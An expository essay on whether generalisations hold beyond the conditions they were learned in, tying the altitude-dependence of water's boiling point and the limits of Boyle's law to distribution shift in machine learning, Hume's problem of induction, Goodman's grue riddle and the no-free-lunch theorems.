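# How far learned generalisations hold outside their original context, and whether their limits must be stated

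## What it means for a generalisation to hold outside its context

A generalisation is a rule that a learner draws from observed cases and applies to unobserved ones. The learner may be a person, who can usually put the rule into words, or a computer model, which encodes it in a large set of numbers during training. The rule may fail under conditions that differ from those of the observed cases. Philosophers have discussed this problem at least since David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that a regularity observed so far need not continue. Engineers meet it when a model that did well in testing does badly in use. The problem raises the questions of what could make a generalisation hold under conditions other than those in which it was learned, and whether it must come with an explicit statement of where it applies.

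### The boiling point of water

A cook who lives by the sea measures the temperature of boiling water many times and concludes that water boils at 100°C. This rule fails in the mountains. Colorado State University Extension lists a boiling point of 212°F (100°C) at sea level and 193°F (about 89°C) at 10,000 feet (roughly 3,000 metres). The boiling point drops because water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air, and air pressure falls with height. The US Department of Agriculture gives air pressure as 14.7 pounds per square inch at sea level and 10.2 at 10,000 feet. Even at 5,000 feet, simmered meat may need a quarter more time to cook.

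The cook can keep the rule as it is and expect exceptions. Many everyday generalisations work this way. People still say that birds can fly, even though they know penguins can't. Philosophers call such rules *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) separates definite laws, which list the disturbing factors they exclude, from indefinite ones, which exclude them without listing them. "Birds can fly" is indefinite, because the list of things that can stop a bird from flying has no obvious end. Keeping the rule unchanged causes no problems for a cook who never leaves the coast, but on the mountain it gives a figure that is wrong by ten degrees, with no warning of the error.

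Another repair is to add a condition, so that the rule becomes "water boils at 100°C at a pressure of one atmosphere". One atmosphere is the standard value for air pressure at sea level, and air pressure is lower at 3,000 metres. This removes the rule's false prediction at that height but leaves it with no prediction there. The cook learns not to trust the old figure but still doesn't know how hot the water will get.

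The condition "at one atmosphere" is also incomplete, because it leaves out at least the vessel, the dissolved air and the manner of heating. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, repeated eighteenth- and nineteenth-century experiments at ordinary atmospheric pressure and found that the boiling temperature varied by about 3°C with the material of the vessel, from lowest in metal to higher in glass and highest in some ceramics. When Chang removed the dissolved air and heated the water gently, it reached 108–109°C and then exploded out of the flask. In the 1770s, the Genevan physicist Jean-André De Luc shook a sealed bottle of water for four weeks to drive out the air, and that water reached 112.2°C. Scientists of the period knew about such variation, and in 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to settle how thermometer makers should fix the boiling point.

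The remaining repair is to replace the rule with a law that includes pressure as a variable: water boils at the temperature at which its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure. At 10.2 pounds per square inch (about 70 kilopascals), the law gives a boiling point of 90°C. At 5,000 feet, where the pressure is 12.3 pounds per square inch (about 85 kilopascals), it gives 95°C, which matches the 203°F in the Colorado table. The law covers the coast, the mountain and the altitudes between, and the cook's old rule is the special case at sea level. However, the law also has limits, because it gives the temperature at which liquid and vapour balance, and Chang's de-gassed water went well past that temperature before it boiled.

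The history of Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, runs along similar lines. Allchin, in *Teaching Science Lawlessly*, adds the missing conditions one at a time. The pressure must stay below about ten atmospheres. The temperature must be well above the very low range, and it must also stay constant, although the formula does not mention temperature. The volume must not be too small, and the gas must be of a suitable kind. In the 1870s and 1880s Johannes van der Waals took several of these conditions into the equation itself. For one mole of gas it reads

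$$\left(P + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT,$$

where *P* is pressure, *V* volume, *T* temperature and *R* a universal constant. The constants *a* and *b* correct for the attraction between molecules and for their size, and they differ from gas to gas: *a* is about a hundred times larger for carbon dioxide than for helium. The wider law thus needs more information about each case than the narrow one did. Anyone who does not know which gas is in the vessel cannot use it.

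### Context, scope condition and domain of validity

The *context* of a generalisation is the set of conditions under which the observed cases arose, including those nobody recorded. For the cook, it includes sea-level pressure, a metal pan and tap water with air in it. A *scope condition* specifies where the generalisation applies. It is explicit if someone states it, as in "at one atmosphere", and tacit if people rely on it without stating it. The *domain of validity* is the set of circumstances in which the generalisation in fact holds, whether or not anyone knows its limits. "Context" has another meaning in work on language models. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) covers a different subject, in which a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning steps that do not appear in the text before the conclusion.

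A rule's domain of validity can differ from the context in which it was learned. A rule learned in one harbour town holds in every other harbour town with similar pans, so its domain is much wider than its context. Generalising would be pointless if domains were never wider than contexts. The domain also depends on how much error the user will accept. According to the USDA, water's boiling point drops by just under 1°F for every 500 feet of altitude, so a cook who tolerates an error of 1°C can use the sea-level rule up to nearly 300 metres. A chemist who needs accuracy to a tenth of a degree has to stop using it at a much lower altitude.

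A scope condition states where a generalisation holds, and it can be explicit and still be wrong. For the generalisation that water boils at 100°C, the condition "at one atmosphere" is too broad, because de-gassed water in a clean flask can be heated past that temperature without boiling. The condition "at sea level" would wrongly exclude a high-altitude cabin pressurised to one atmosphere.

Machine learning has a more exact vocabulary for the same distinctions. Researchers treat cases as draws from a probability distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer. A model's training examples come from the *training distribution*, and the cases it meets in use come from the *deployment distribution*. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*, and cases from a distribution other than the training distribution are *out of distribution*. *A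 Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that calling cases out of distribution does not by itself determine what changed. The change may be in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and answers, or in both, and the description can depend on what the learner recorded. On the mountain, a cook who has always noted the air pressure sees an unfamiliar reading, while one who never noted it sees the same water on the same stove behave differently.

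### Four things that are easily confused

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the example of a conservation project that wants to count the seabass passing through a narrow strait in a coastal river. An underwater camera photographs whatever moves. The project reduces each picture to two numbers, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness, and people label several days' pictures by hand as seabass or not. A learning algorithm then infers a classifier, a rule that sorts new pictures into the two groups.

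How well the classifier fits the observed cases is easy to establish, since it only takes counting. If it mislabels 20 of 1,000 training pictures, its training error is 2%. For a classifier *h* and a sample *S* of *m* labelled pictures (*x*, *y*), the training error is

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of pictures in } S \text{ with } h(x) \neq y}{m}.$$

A low training error alone is little evidence that a model will work on new pictures. A table that stored the thousand pictures with their labels would have a training error of zero but couldn't label a picture of a new fish.

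Success on new cases from the same source is another quantity, the *true risk*. This is the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh picture from the distribution *D* that produced the training pictures:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,h(X) \neq Y\,].$$

Nobody can compute the true risk directly, because nobody knows the distribution *D*. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) define good generalisation as a small gap between training error and true risk. By this definition, a classifier whose training error and true risk are both 40% generalises well even though it performs badly, because its training error accurately estimates its true risk.

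In standard learning theory, the step from training error to true risk depends on the independence assumption, under which the training cases and the later test cases all come from one unchanging distribution and no draw influences any other. If the algorithm also chooses from a class of rules that is not too flexible, it can be proved that with enough training cases the training error of every rule in the class is probably close to its true risk. This result holds for any distribution that stays the same between training and testing.

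Researchers disagree about how often real data meet the assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider it safe for handwritten digits from many writers, but heavily violated in drug discovery, where testing is so expensive that chemists hand-pick the few compounds they test. Sterkenburg cites one statistician who finds it quite realistic in some situations and another who is more sceptical. He adds that it is already a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption, the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that the problem of induction remains even so. For a trained model, the assumption is a scope condition on the error estimate, which applies to cases that arise in the same way as the training cases. Textbooks state this condition explicitly, but the classifier contains only a boundary between two groups of pictures, so someone who receives it without its history cannot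 infer the condition from it.

Success on cases from a different source falls outside that guarantee. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the single distribution as a contract that deployment often breaks: a medical model moves to another hospital, or a vision system gets a new camera in a new climate. With *P* for the training distribution and *Q* for the deployment distribution, Zhao writes the error of a model *f* in use as

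$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f),$$

where the last term is the price of changing distributions. Classical theory helps with the first term on the right. More data from *P* improve the estimate of that term, but without some assumption that connects *P* with *Q* they give no bound on the price. Ten thousand more kettles at sea level would make the cook more confident of the figure of 100°C and would bring the cook no closer to the right figure for the mountain. Time alone can change the source, too. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, mention models that predict electricity demand from past records of usage, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy.

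A reader who learns only that a medical prediction model is "validated" does not know how far its performance has been shown to generalise. *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research* uses "apparent performance" for results on the data that produced the model, "internal validation" for checks that reuse or resample those data, and "external validation" for tests on new subjects. These new subjects may be next year's patients at the same hospital or patients on another continent, so success in external validation can support quite different claims. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the term "validation" ill defined and warns that performance often looks excellent on the development data but drops considerably on separate data, even from the same population.

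A model can perform badly on unfamiliar cases without giving any sign that they are unfamiliar. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines small neural networks of a common type, which build curves from straight segments, as they learn the function *x*² from points between −3 and 3. Inside that interval, the segments can follow the curve closely. Outside it, there are no data to make the line bend, so the last segment continues straight. A line that leaves the curve at *x* = 3 with the curve's own slope reaches 51 at *x* = 10, where the correct value is 100. The network performs the same operation inside and outside the interval, and its output gives no indication that it is less reliable outside.

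Knowing whether a rule still applies is separate from having an accurate rule. A cook who has left the coast could learn from a barometer that the pressure has changed, but still not know at what temperature water will boil. Conversely, a rule may still hold on the far side of a mountain range even though its user can find this out only by trying it.

### Three answers to test

One view is that a generalisation's limits must be stated. On this view, "water boils at 100°C" is strictly speaking false, and a stranger can safely use it only if the words "at one atmosphere" are included. Its defenders need to explain when a statement of the limits is sufficient, given that further conditions kept turning up with Chang's flasks and Boyle's gases.

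Limits may instead stay unstated, because shared practice keeps people within the conditions where the generalisation holds. In a supplementary note, *Discussion point 2*, Chang explains that hardly anyone notices the variation in water's boiling temperature because people nearly always boil it the same way, in broad vessels over strong heat from below. A civilisation that had only hot sand and narrow-necked flasks would routinely see superheated water. But practices change. Microwave ovens heat water evenly and without a hot surface, and people have discovered the unstated condition when adding instant coffee made the cup boil over violently.

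The third answer is that a generalisation with limits should be replaced by a better model that takes the varying condition as an input, as the vapour-pressure law does for altitude. Where such a model exists, a list of exceptions seems to have no advantage except convenience. But someone has to discover which condition matters, and a learner who has only made observations at sea level has never seen the pressure change enough to suspect it.

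## Hume on regularity and necessity

David Hume's doubts about generalisation apply to the cook's rule even in the kitchen by the sea where it was learned, as well as on the mountain where it fails. In his view, a thousand kettles that boiled at 100°C do not show that the next one on the same stove must do so, and no argument from them shows even that it probably will. He gave a separate argument for each claim, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). One concerns the source of our idea that a cause makes its effect necessary, and the other concerns what entitles anyone to infer unobserved cases from observed ones.

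### The idea of necessity

When one billiard ball strikes another, an onlooker sees the first ball move, the contact, and the second ball move. The onlooker does not see anything that makes the second motion unavoidable. Hume, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, which is section 7 of the *Enquiry*, says that events seem "conjoined, but never connected". Together with the longer version that Hume gives in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, in the *Treatise*, the argument has four premises:

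1. Every idea copies some earlier impression, which may come from the senses or from inner feeling.
2. A single case of cause and effect gives us no impression of a tie between the two events.
3. Repetition of the case reveals nothing new in the objects and adds nothing to them.
4. Repetition does change the observer, who comes by habit to expect the second event on seeing the first, and who feels this expectation.

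Hume argues that any idea of necessity must copy some impression, and that the only new impression repetition supplies is a feeling of expectation. He concludes that necessity exists in the mind and not in objects.

Hume's premise that every idea copies an impression is the easiest to reject. Lipton, in *Waiting for Hume*, calls it implausibly restrictive, but finds that this weakness strangely does not diminish Hume's argument that we cannot conceive of a real connection between objects. Someone who drops the premise may get the idea of necessity from something other than an impression, but must still point to an experience of necessity operating.

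Our own will seems the most obvious source of such an experience, since we seem to feel our power to move a hand. Hume replies that we can move our tongue and fingers but not our heart or liver, and that we know this only from experience. A man whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it with the same sense of command as before. If we perceived the power itself, Hume adds, we would also know why it extends only as far as it does. Likewise, if we could perceive the necessary connection behind a generalisation, we would also perceive where the generalisation holds. On Hume's account we perceive only sequences of events, so we have to learn a generalisation's limits from cases where it fails.

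Hume's premise is that repetition neither adds anything to the objects nor reveals anything new about them. It adds nothing because today's collision and one a year ago have no influence on each other. To show that it reveals nothing, Hume refers back to his argument about induction. If no reasoning leads from repeated cases to anything beyond them, repetition cannot reveal a hidden connection. The argument about necessity therefore depends partly on the one about induction, but not the reverse, since Hume deliberately avoids relying on his account of power when he presents the problem of induction. Refuting that account would not resolve the problem.

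Hume denies only that we can observe a necessary connection in objects or form an idea of one there. He allows that objects may have qualities we know nothing about, and that like events follow like events whether or not anyone is watching. In the first of his two definitions, a cause is an object that precedes and adjoins another, where all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second. Since "all" includes unobserved cases, calling one collision the cause of one motion is, by this definition, already a generalisation with no limit of place or time.

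### The dilemma about induction

A person has often eaten bread of a certain colour and texture, and it has always been nourishing. The person expects the next similar loaf to nourish too. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, which is section 4 of the *Enquiry*, asks what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one. The *Treatise* names the principle on which such reasoning would have to rely: as Hume puts it in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, cases we have not experienced must resemble those we have. Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument from eight premises, which are in substance:

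1. Every argument is either demonstrative, proceeding without appeal to observation, or probable, proceeding from experience.
2. An inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what it would be contradictory to deny.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not contradictory.
5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
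6. An argument cannot support a principle that it presupposes.
7. If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the unobserved ones.
8. An inference without such a chain of reasoning has no justification.

The third and fourth premises rule out a demonstrative argument for uniformity, and the fifth and sixth rule out a probable one. Under the first premise, every argument is one or the other, so there is no argument for uniformity.

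In support of the fourth premise, Hume points out that we can clearly conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. This excludes a proof that nature will stay the same, but perhaps not a proof that it probably will. In the eighteenth century Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to reason from a sample to its source. Suppose that someone draws *N* balls from an urn, replacing each one, and *w* of them are white. On Laplace's rule, the probability that the next ball is white is

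$$\frac{w+1}{N+2}.$$

After 100 white balls in 100 draws, the probability that the next ball is white is 101/102, or about 0.99. The arithmetic needs no observation, but it assumes that the proportion of white balls stays fixed, that the draws are independent, and that every proportion was equally likely at the start. In these terms, Hume's question is whether tomorrow's kettle is a draw from the same urn as yesterday's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the calculation may clarify the uniformity principle more than it supports it.

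The appeal to experience is circular, though it is more tempting because people have relied on past regularities for millennia and mostly done well. That record bears on the future only if the future resembles the past, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Lipton regards this circle as Hume's distinctive contribution. Earlier sceptics had noticed that observed cases never guarantee the next one, but people can live with that doubt, since probability is enough for choosing what to do. A circular argument gives no reason at all for its conclusion. On Lipton's reading, Hume therefore leaves us with no more reason to trust science than to trust animal entrails as a guide to the future.

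Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant to go that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not produce our expectations. On that reading, the argument stops before the eighth premise. This fits Hume's remark that infants and animals also learn from experience. A child who has touched a candle flame avoids candles, and nobody supposes that the child has worked out an argument. Hume also says that he is quite satisfied as an agent, but that as a philosopher he wants to know the foundation of the inference. Most later writers have nevertheless taken the argument as a challenge to justify induction.

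### Replies that dispute a premise

The uniformity principle is vague, since the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on all later ones. The philosopher Elliott Sober charges Hume with a quantifier-shift fallacy, a mistake about the order of "every" and "some". Every child has a mother, but it does not follow that some one woman is the mother of every child. Likewise, with *P*(*i*, *p*) for "inference *i* presupposes *p*",

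$$\forall i\,\exists p\;P(i,p) \quad\text{does not entail}\quad \exists p\,\forall i\;P(i,p).$$

The inference about the kettle may presuppose steady air pressure, and the inference about the bread may presuppose that human digestion has not changed. If each inference has a different presupposition, one can support another without circular reasoning.

But that second inference also needs support, so a regress replaces the circle. Sober himself did not think this changed the sceptical conclusion much. Samir Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a circle, and John Norton claims that the regress ends harmlessly and the problem dissolves. *Okasha on inductive scepticism* disputes Okasha's view that we are entitled to the background beliefs on which these inferences depend. It adds that the situations relevant to the sceptic are those in which people have little background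 theory, and that such situations do occur in science. Hume had also considered a similar regress, in which someone defends each appeal to experience with another, and concluded that such reasoning has no foundation. Sober's charge is a good objection to the claim that one principle underlies all induction, but it does not supply the justification Hume asked for.

David Armstrong and John Foster try to use laws of nature to justify inferences from observed to unobserved cases. Beebee (2011) explains Armstrong's version in *Necessary connections and the problem of induction*. For Armstrong, a law that all *F*s are *G*s is a relation of necessity between the two properties, which guarantees that anything with the first also has the second. On this view, we infer such a law as the best explanation of why all observed *F*s have been *G*s, then deduce from it that unobserved *F*s are *G*s too.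 Armstrong takes inference to the best explanation to be rational in itself, without support from the uniformity principle. A bare regularity could not provide the explanation, because "all *F*s are *G*s" only repeats the observed cases and adds the unobserved ones, and neither part explains why the observed *F*s were *G*s.

Beebee grants all this for the sake of argument but offers a rival explanation, that perhaps being *F* has necessitated being *G* so far. This explains the observed cases as well as a timeless law does, but implies nothing about the next case. It is also at least as probable as the timeless law, which entails it. Foster objects that a law restricted to one period would be more mysterious than one that always holds, because we would want to know what was special about the moment it lapsed. Beebee replies that "so far" doesn't specify any such moment and leaves open whether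 the necessitation will continue. She adds that a lapse would surprise only people who already expect regularities to last, and the sceptic doubts that this expectation is justified.

The dispute applies to place as well as time. Observations on the coast fit equally well a law that water boils at 100°C everywhere and a law that it does so near sea level. Here the restricted law is closer to the truth. Foster could answer that the vapour-pressure law explains the restriction, but no one would have reached that law from the coastal observations alone. Even if nature contains necessary connections, the observed cases do not determine how far each one extends.

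Reliabilists dispute the demand for an argument. They hold that a belief is justified if the method that produced it is reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. They can then accept the argument that induction is reliable because it has a good record. That argument uses the inductive rule, but James Van Cleve and David Papineau hold that such circularity is vicious only when the rule's reliability is among the premises, which it is not here. Critics point out that a perverse rule can support itself in the same way. A "counterinductivist" infers from a run of past cases that most cases will go the other way. This rule has mostly failed, so applying it to its own record leads to the conclusion that it will mostly succeed. Papineau concedes that the inductive defence cannot persuade a counterinductivist or a sceptic, and presents it as a consistency check for people who already trust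 induction.

This modest result bears on how far a generalisation holds, because a method may be reliable in one environment and unreliable in another. The cook's habit of trusting the old figure produces justified beliefs on the coast but not on the mountain, though it feels the same to the cook in both places.

### Replies that lower the standard

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and tried to justify induction without showing that its predictions are probably true. He compared our position with that of a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. If an event has occurred *m* times in *n* observations, the inductive rule is to estimate its long-run frequency as *m*/*n*. If the frequency approaches a limit as the observations continue, the rule's estimates will eventually come as close to that limit as we like. If there is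 no limit, no method can find it, so we lose nothing by using the rule.

Too many other rules have the same guarantee. One such rule divides the observed frequency by ten for the first million observations and then follows Reichenbach's rule. It converges to the same limit, but after a hundred loaves have all nourished, it gives the next one a 10% chance of nourishing. Reichenbach preferred his own rule for its simplicity, which is a reason of convenience. Long-run convergence also places no constraint on the short run, where people make their decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marc Lange's objection that the advice to try is good only if we lose nothing by trying.

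Gerhard Schurz has developed Reichenbach's approach with theorems from machine learning. His method, called meta-induction, applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. It predicts a weighted average of the available methods' predictions, setting each weight by comparing that method's past success with its own. Schurz shows that, whatever the data, the long-run success of this strategy approaches that of the best available method, and that it can fall behind only by a limited amount in the short run. Neither result assumes that nature is uniform. Schurz then observes that ordinary induction has so far done much better than rivals such as soothsaying. Since meta-induction favours whatever has done best, it now favours ordinary induction.

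The theorem is an advance on Reichenbach because it covers success in prediction as well as long-run frequencies. But it guarantees only that meta-induction will do about as well as the best available method, and all of the methods may be poor. Schurz's original results also require the number of methods to be finite. Tom Sterkenburg objects that these results justify following meta-induction, but justify at most the next prediction of ordinary induction. Even that holds only if ordinary induction's past success has given it so much weight that its prediction nearly matches meta-induction's.

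A cook predicting the boiling point of water illustrates what the guarantee means for someone who changes context. The cook takes a weighted average of two methods, one that always predicts 100°C and one that reads the boiling point from a pressure table. Both methods are equally successful on the coast, so suppose the cook gives them equal weight. At 10,000 feet, where water boils at 90°C, the cook's first prediction is 95°C. The weights will move towards the pressure table only as the cook's errors accumulate. If nobody has yet drawn up a pressure table, the cook has no better method to favour.

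### The next kettle and the mountain

Hume's dilemma applies to any new case, however close it is to the old ones. Hume writes that past experience gives certain information only about the precise objects and period it covered. Lipton stresses that the argument undermines even modest inferences. Descartes had worried about the step from sensations to an external world, but Hume's argument applies even to the step from one observed loaf to another of the same sort that nobody has yet eaten.

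Adding a scope condition therefore does not answer Hume. A rule restricted to one atmosphere of pressure still covers tomorrow's kettle on the coast, so the dilemma still applies. The cook can narrow the rule further by specifying the kitchen, the pan and the month, but as long as it covers any unobserved case, someone can ask what supports the step to that case. A rule that covers no unobserved cases is not a generalisation, because it only records past boilings.

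Hume raises a further difficulty for conditions that people can check by looking. He says that an object's hidden nature, and with it all its effects, may change while its visible qualities stay the same, and that this sometimes happens. Chang's de-gassed water, for example, looked like any other water. A chemist who knows of such cases can add "containing dissolved air" to the rule, but the chemist learned of that condition from experiments and expects it to matter next time because it mattered before.

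Scope conditions are still useful to anyone who trusts induction at all. The narrower rule follows from the wider one, so it is at least as likely to be true. But narrowing the rule does not increase the support that the observations give its predictions.

The dilemma applies equally to the next kettle at home and the first one on the mountain, so it also cannot explain why the cook should trust the old figure more at home. Hume trusted experience more in familiar territory. Against philosophers who held that God directly causes every event, he objected that experience has no authority over subjects that lie wholly outside it. He also noted that we do not expect all eggs to taste alike because they look alike, and that we rely firmly on a regularity only after a long run of uniform trials. P. F. Strawson later described the ordinary standard more fully: evidence for a generalisation grows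 with the number of favourable cases and the variety of circumstances in which they are found. A thousand kettles boiled in one kitchen provide many cases but little variety. This standard supports trusting the figure more on the coast than on the mountain, but critics reply that conforming to it does not show that a prediction is likely to be true.

Resemblance alone also cannot separate near cases from far ones. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti points out that the past and the future may be alike in indefinitely many ways, so people who assume uniformity must also assume which likenesses count. He finds the same need in machine learning. The cook's kettle, carried up the mountain, looks more like the kettle at home than a neighbour's copper pan does. But the neighbour's pan is the nearer case for predicting the boiling point, because air pressure matters much more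 than the look of the vessel. The cook can know this only from other observations, of barometers and of water boiled at other heights. Those observations, too, support a conclusion about the next case only for someone who already accepts some inductions.

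## Why data alone do not settle how a rule extends to new cases

Any set of observations fits many rules that give different predictions for new cases. Someone who trusts induction and expects unobserved cases to resemble observed ones must therefore still decide in which respects they will. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1940s with an invented word, "grue". Computer scientists later proved related results about learning algorithms. The philosopher of science John Norton has argued that only facts about the subject matter can justify choosing one such rule over another.

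### Grue

Call an object *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds that people have examined so far are green, so they are also all grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines before the date are blue, without any emerald having to change colour.

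The usual reply, to choose the simpler rule, does not settle the matter, because which rule is simpler depends on which words are basic, and observations of emeralds cannot determine that. "Green" seems simpler to us because "grue" brings in an arbitrary date. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) reports Goodman's answer, using a slightly different definition in which grue things are green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on, and *bleen* things are blue until that day and green from then on. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue until 1 January 2030 and bleen thereafter", so to them "green" would be the word with the arbitrary date.

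The philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) objects that nobody has a general account of natural kinds. In practice, scientists identify natural kinds from the central terms of their current theories, so restricting induction to natural kinds relies on what they already know about the world. The restriction also gives no measure of how strong an induction over a natural kind is.

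Banning every rule that has an odd boundary would exclude some true rules. The cook's rule needs such a boundary, between the coast and the mountain, although nothing observed on the coast suggests one.

Aaronson and colleagues give a modern version of the riddle. A neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. The network then receives a new photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network may have learned either *x* or *x* ⊕ *y*, which is 1 when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1.

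| Photograph | *x* | *y* | Answer under *x* | Answer under *x* ⊕ *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | 0 | 0 | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | 1 | 0 | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 1 | 1 | dog | cat |

The two rules agree on every training photograph and disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. A million more photographs with red pixels would not distinguish them, and a neural network can represent one nearly as easily as the other. Nobody seriously expects a practical system to start calling cats dogs because of one pixel, but Aaronson and colleagues argue that the classical theorems of learning theory cannot explain why it doesn't.

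Goodman's reply applies here too. If *z* stands for *x* ⊕ *y* and a learner takes *z* as basic, the reversed rule is *z*, and the rule we wanted becomes the more complicated *z* ⊕ *y*. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that success depends on which rules the algorithm adopts by default, even when the training photographs, the new photographs and the set of available rules are fixed. They propose a bias towards rules that depend on few features, and they prove conditions under which such rules carry over to new distributions. This bias favours "green" over "grue", because whether a thing is grue depends on the time as well as the kind of stone. However, the proposal answers Goodman by settling the basic vocabulary in advance, since it assumes that experience comes already divided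 into distinguished features, such as sights and sounds.

### Eight histories of breakfast

Mathematicians have proved, in the no-free-lunch theorems, that every learner needs an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on the previous days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A predictor needs one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible result on the first) and four for the third (one for each possible pair of earlier results). That makes seven guesses, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible predictors.

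The table compares two of them. Both guess "tasty" on the first morning. From then on, the *repeater* predicts the same as yesterday and the *alternator* predicts the opposite.

| History | Repeater's errors | Alternator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each predictor makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. In other words, its error rate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in one, three, three and one of the eight histories. The same holds for all 128 predictors. Once a predictor is fixed, each pattern of hits and misses corresponds to exactly one history, and there are one, three, three and one patterns with no, one, two and three misses. The average error over the eight histories is therefore

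$$\frac{1\cdot 0 + 3\cdot\tfrac13 + 3\cdot\tfrac23 + 1\cdot 1}{8} = \frac12 ,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose a learner must sort bowls of oatmeal into two groups, and each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That gives eight kinds of bowl. If the learner has tasted six kinds and knows their groups, there are four possible ways to group the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in one. The groups of the six kinds it has tasted do not change this count.

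David Wolpert, who published the best-known of these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, this applies even to cross-validation, the standard procedure of testing learning methods on data held back from their training and choosing the one that does best. It would be no better justified than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst.

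Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it rests on an average that gives each history the same probability, 1/8. This amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from experience. After two tasty mornings, TTT and TTN are equally probable, so the chance of a third tasty morning is still 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a thousand. Laplace's rule gives 3/4 after two tasty mornings. Laplace also began with a uniform assumption, but his allows learning because it treats every *proportion* of tasty mornings as equally likely, while Wolpert's average treats every *sequence* as equally likely.

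Wolpert defended his uniform average over possible worlds by arguing that another weighting might favour one algorithm, but a different one might equally favour its rival, and across all weightings the advantages cancel out. He concluded that anyone who uses a particular algorithm has to show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only repeats the uniform average one level up, and that Wolpert is the one who has to justify it. They also doubt that a probability over possible worlds has a clear meaning. If it expresses someone's degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians have long given up the idea that a uniform distribution is the objectively right one. If it is a physical chance, someone has to say what process picks worlds at random.

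A weaker result, which does not rely on averaging, is that for every algorithm that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other algorithm does well. In a standard textbook version, the training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. For every algorithm, there is then some situation in which its expected error exceeds 1/4, although another algorithm would make no errors. The result rules out a universal learner that works from data alone, but it does not imply that all learners are equally good.

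### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods require users to supply a *model* as well as data. A model here is a set of candidate rules or a prior probability distribution over candidates, and it carries the inductive bias. One can therefore ask whether such a method makes good use of the model it is given, but it makes no sense to ask whether the method works in general.

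In *empirical risk minimisation*, the user chooses a set *F* of candidate classifiers, and the algorithm picks the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. Suppose that *F* is finite and that the *n* examples are independent draws from one distribution. Then the expected true risk of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best classifier in *F* by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}} .$$

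With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the bound is just under 0.02, or about two extra errors in a hundred. It holds for any distribution. The same mathematics shows that picking the candidate with the most training errors gives a result close to the worst candidate in *F*. So for any given *F* that is not too complex, minimising training errors is provably better than maximising them. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch result, because *F* may contain no good classifier, in which case even its best candidate performs poorly.

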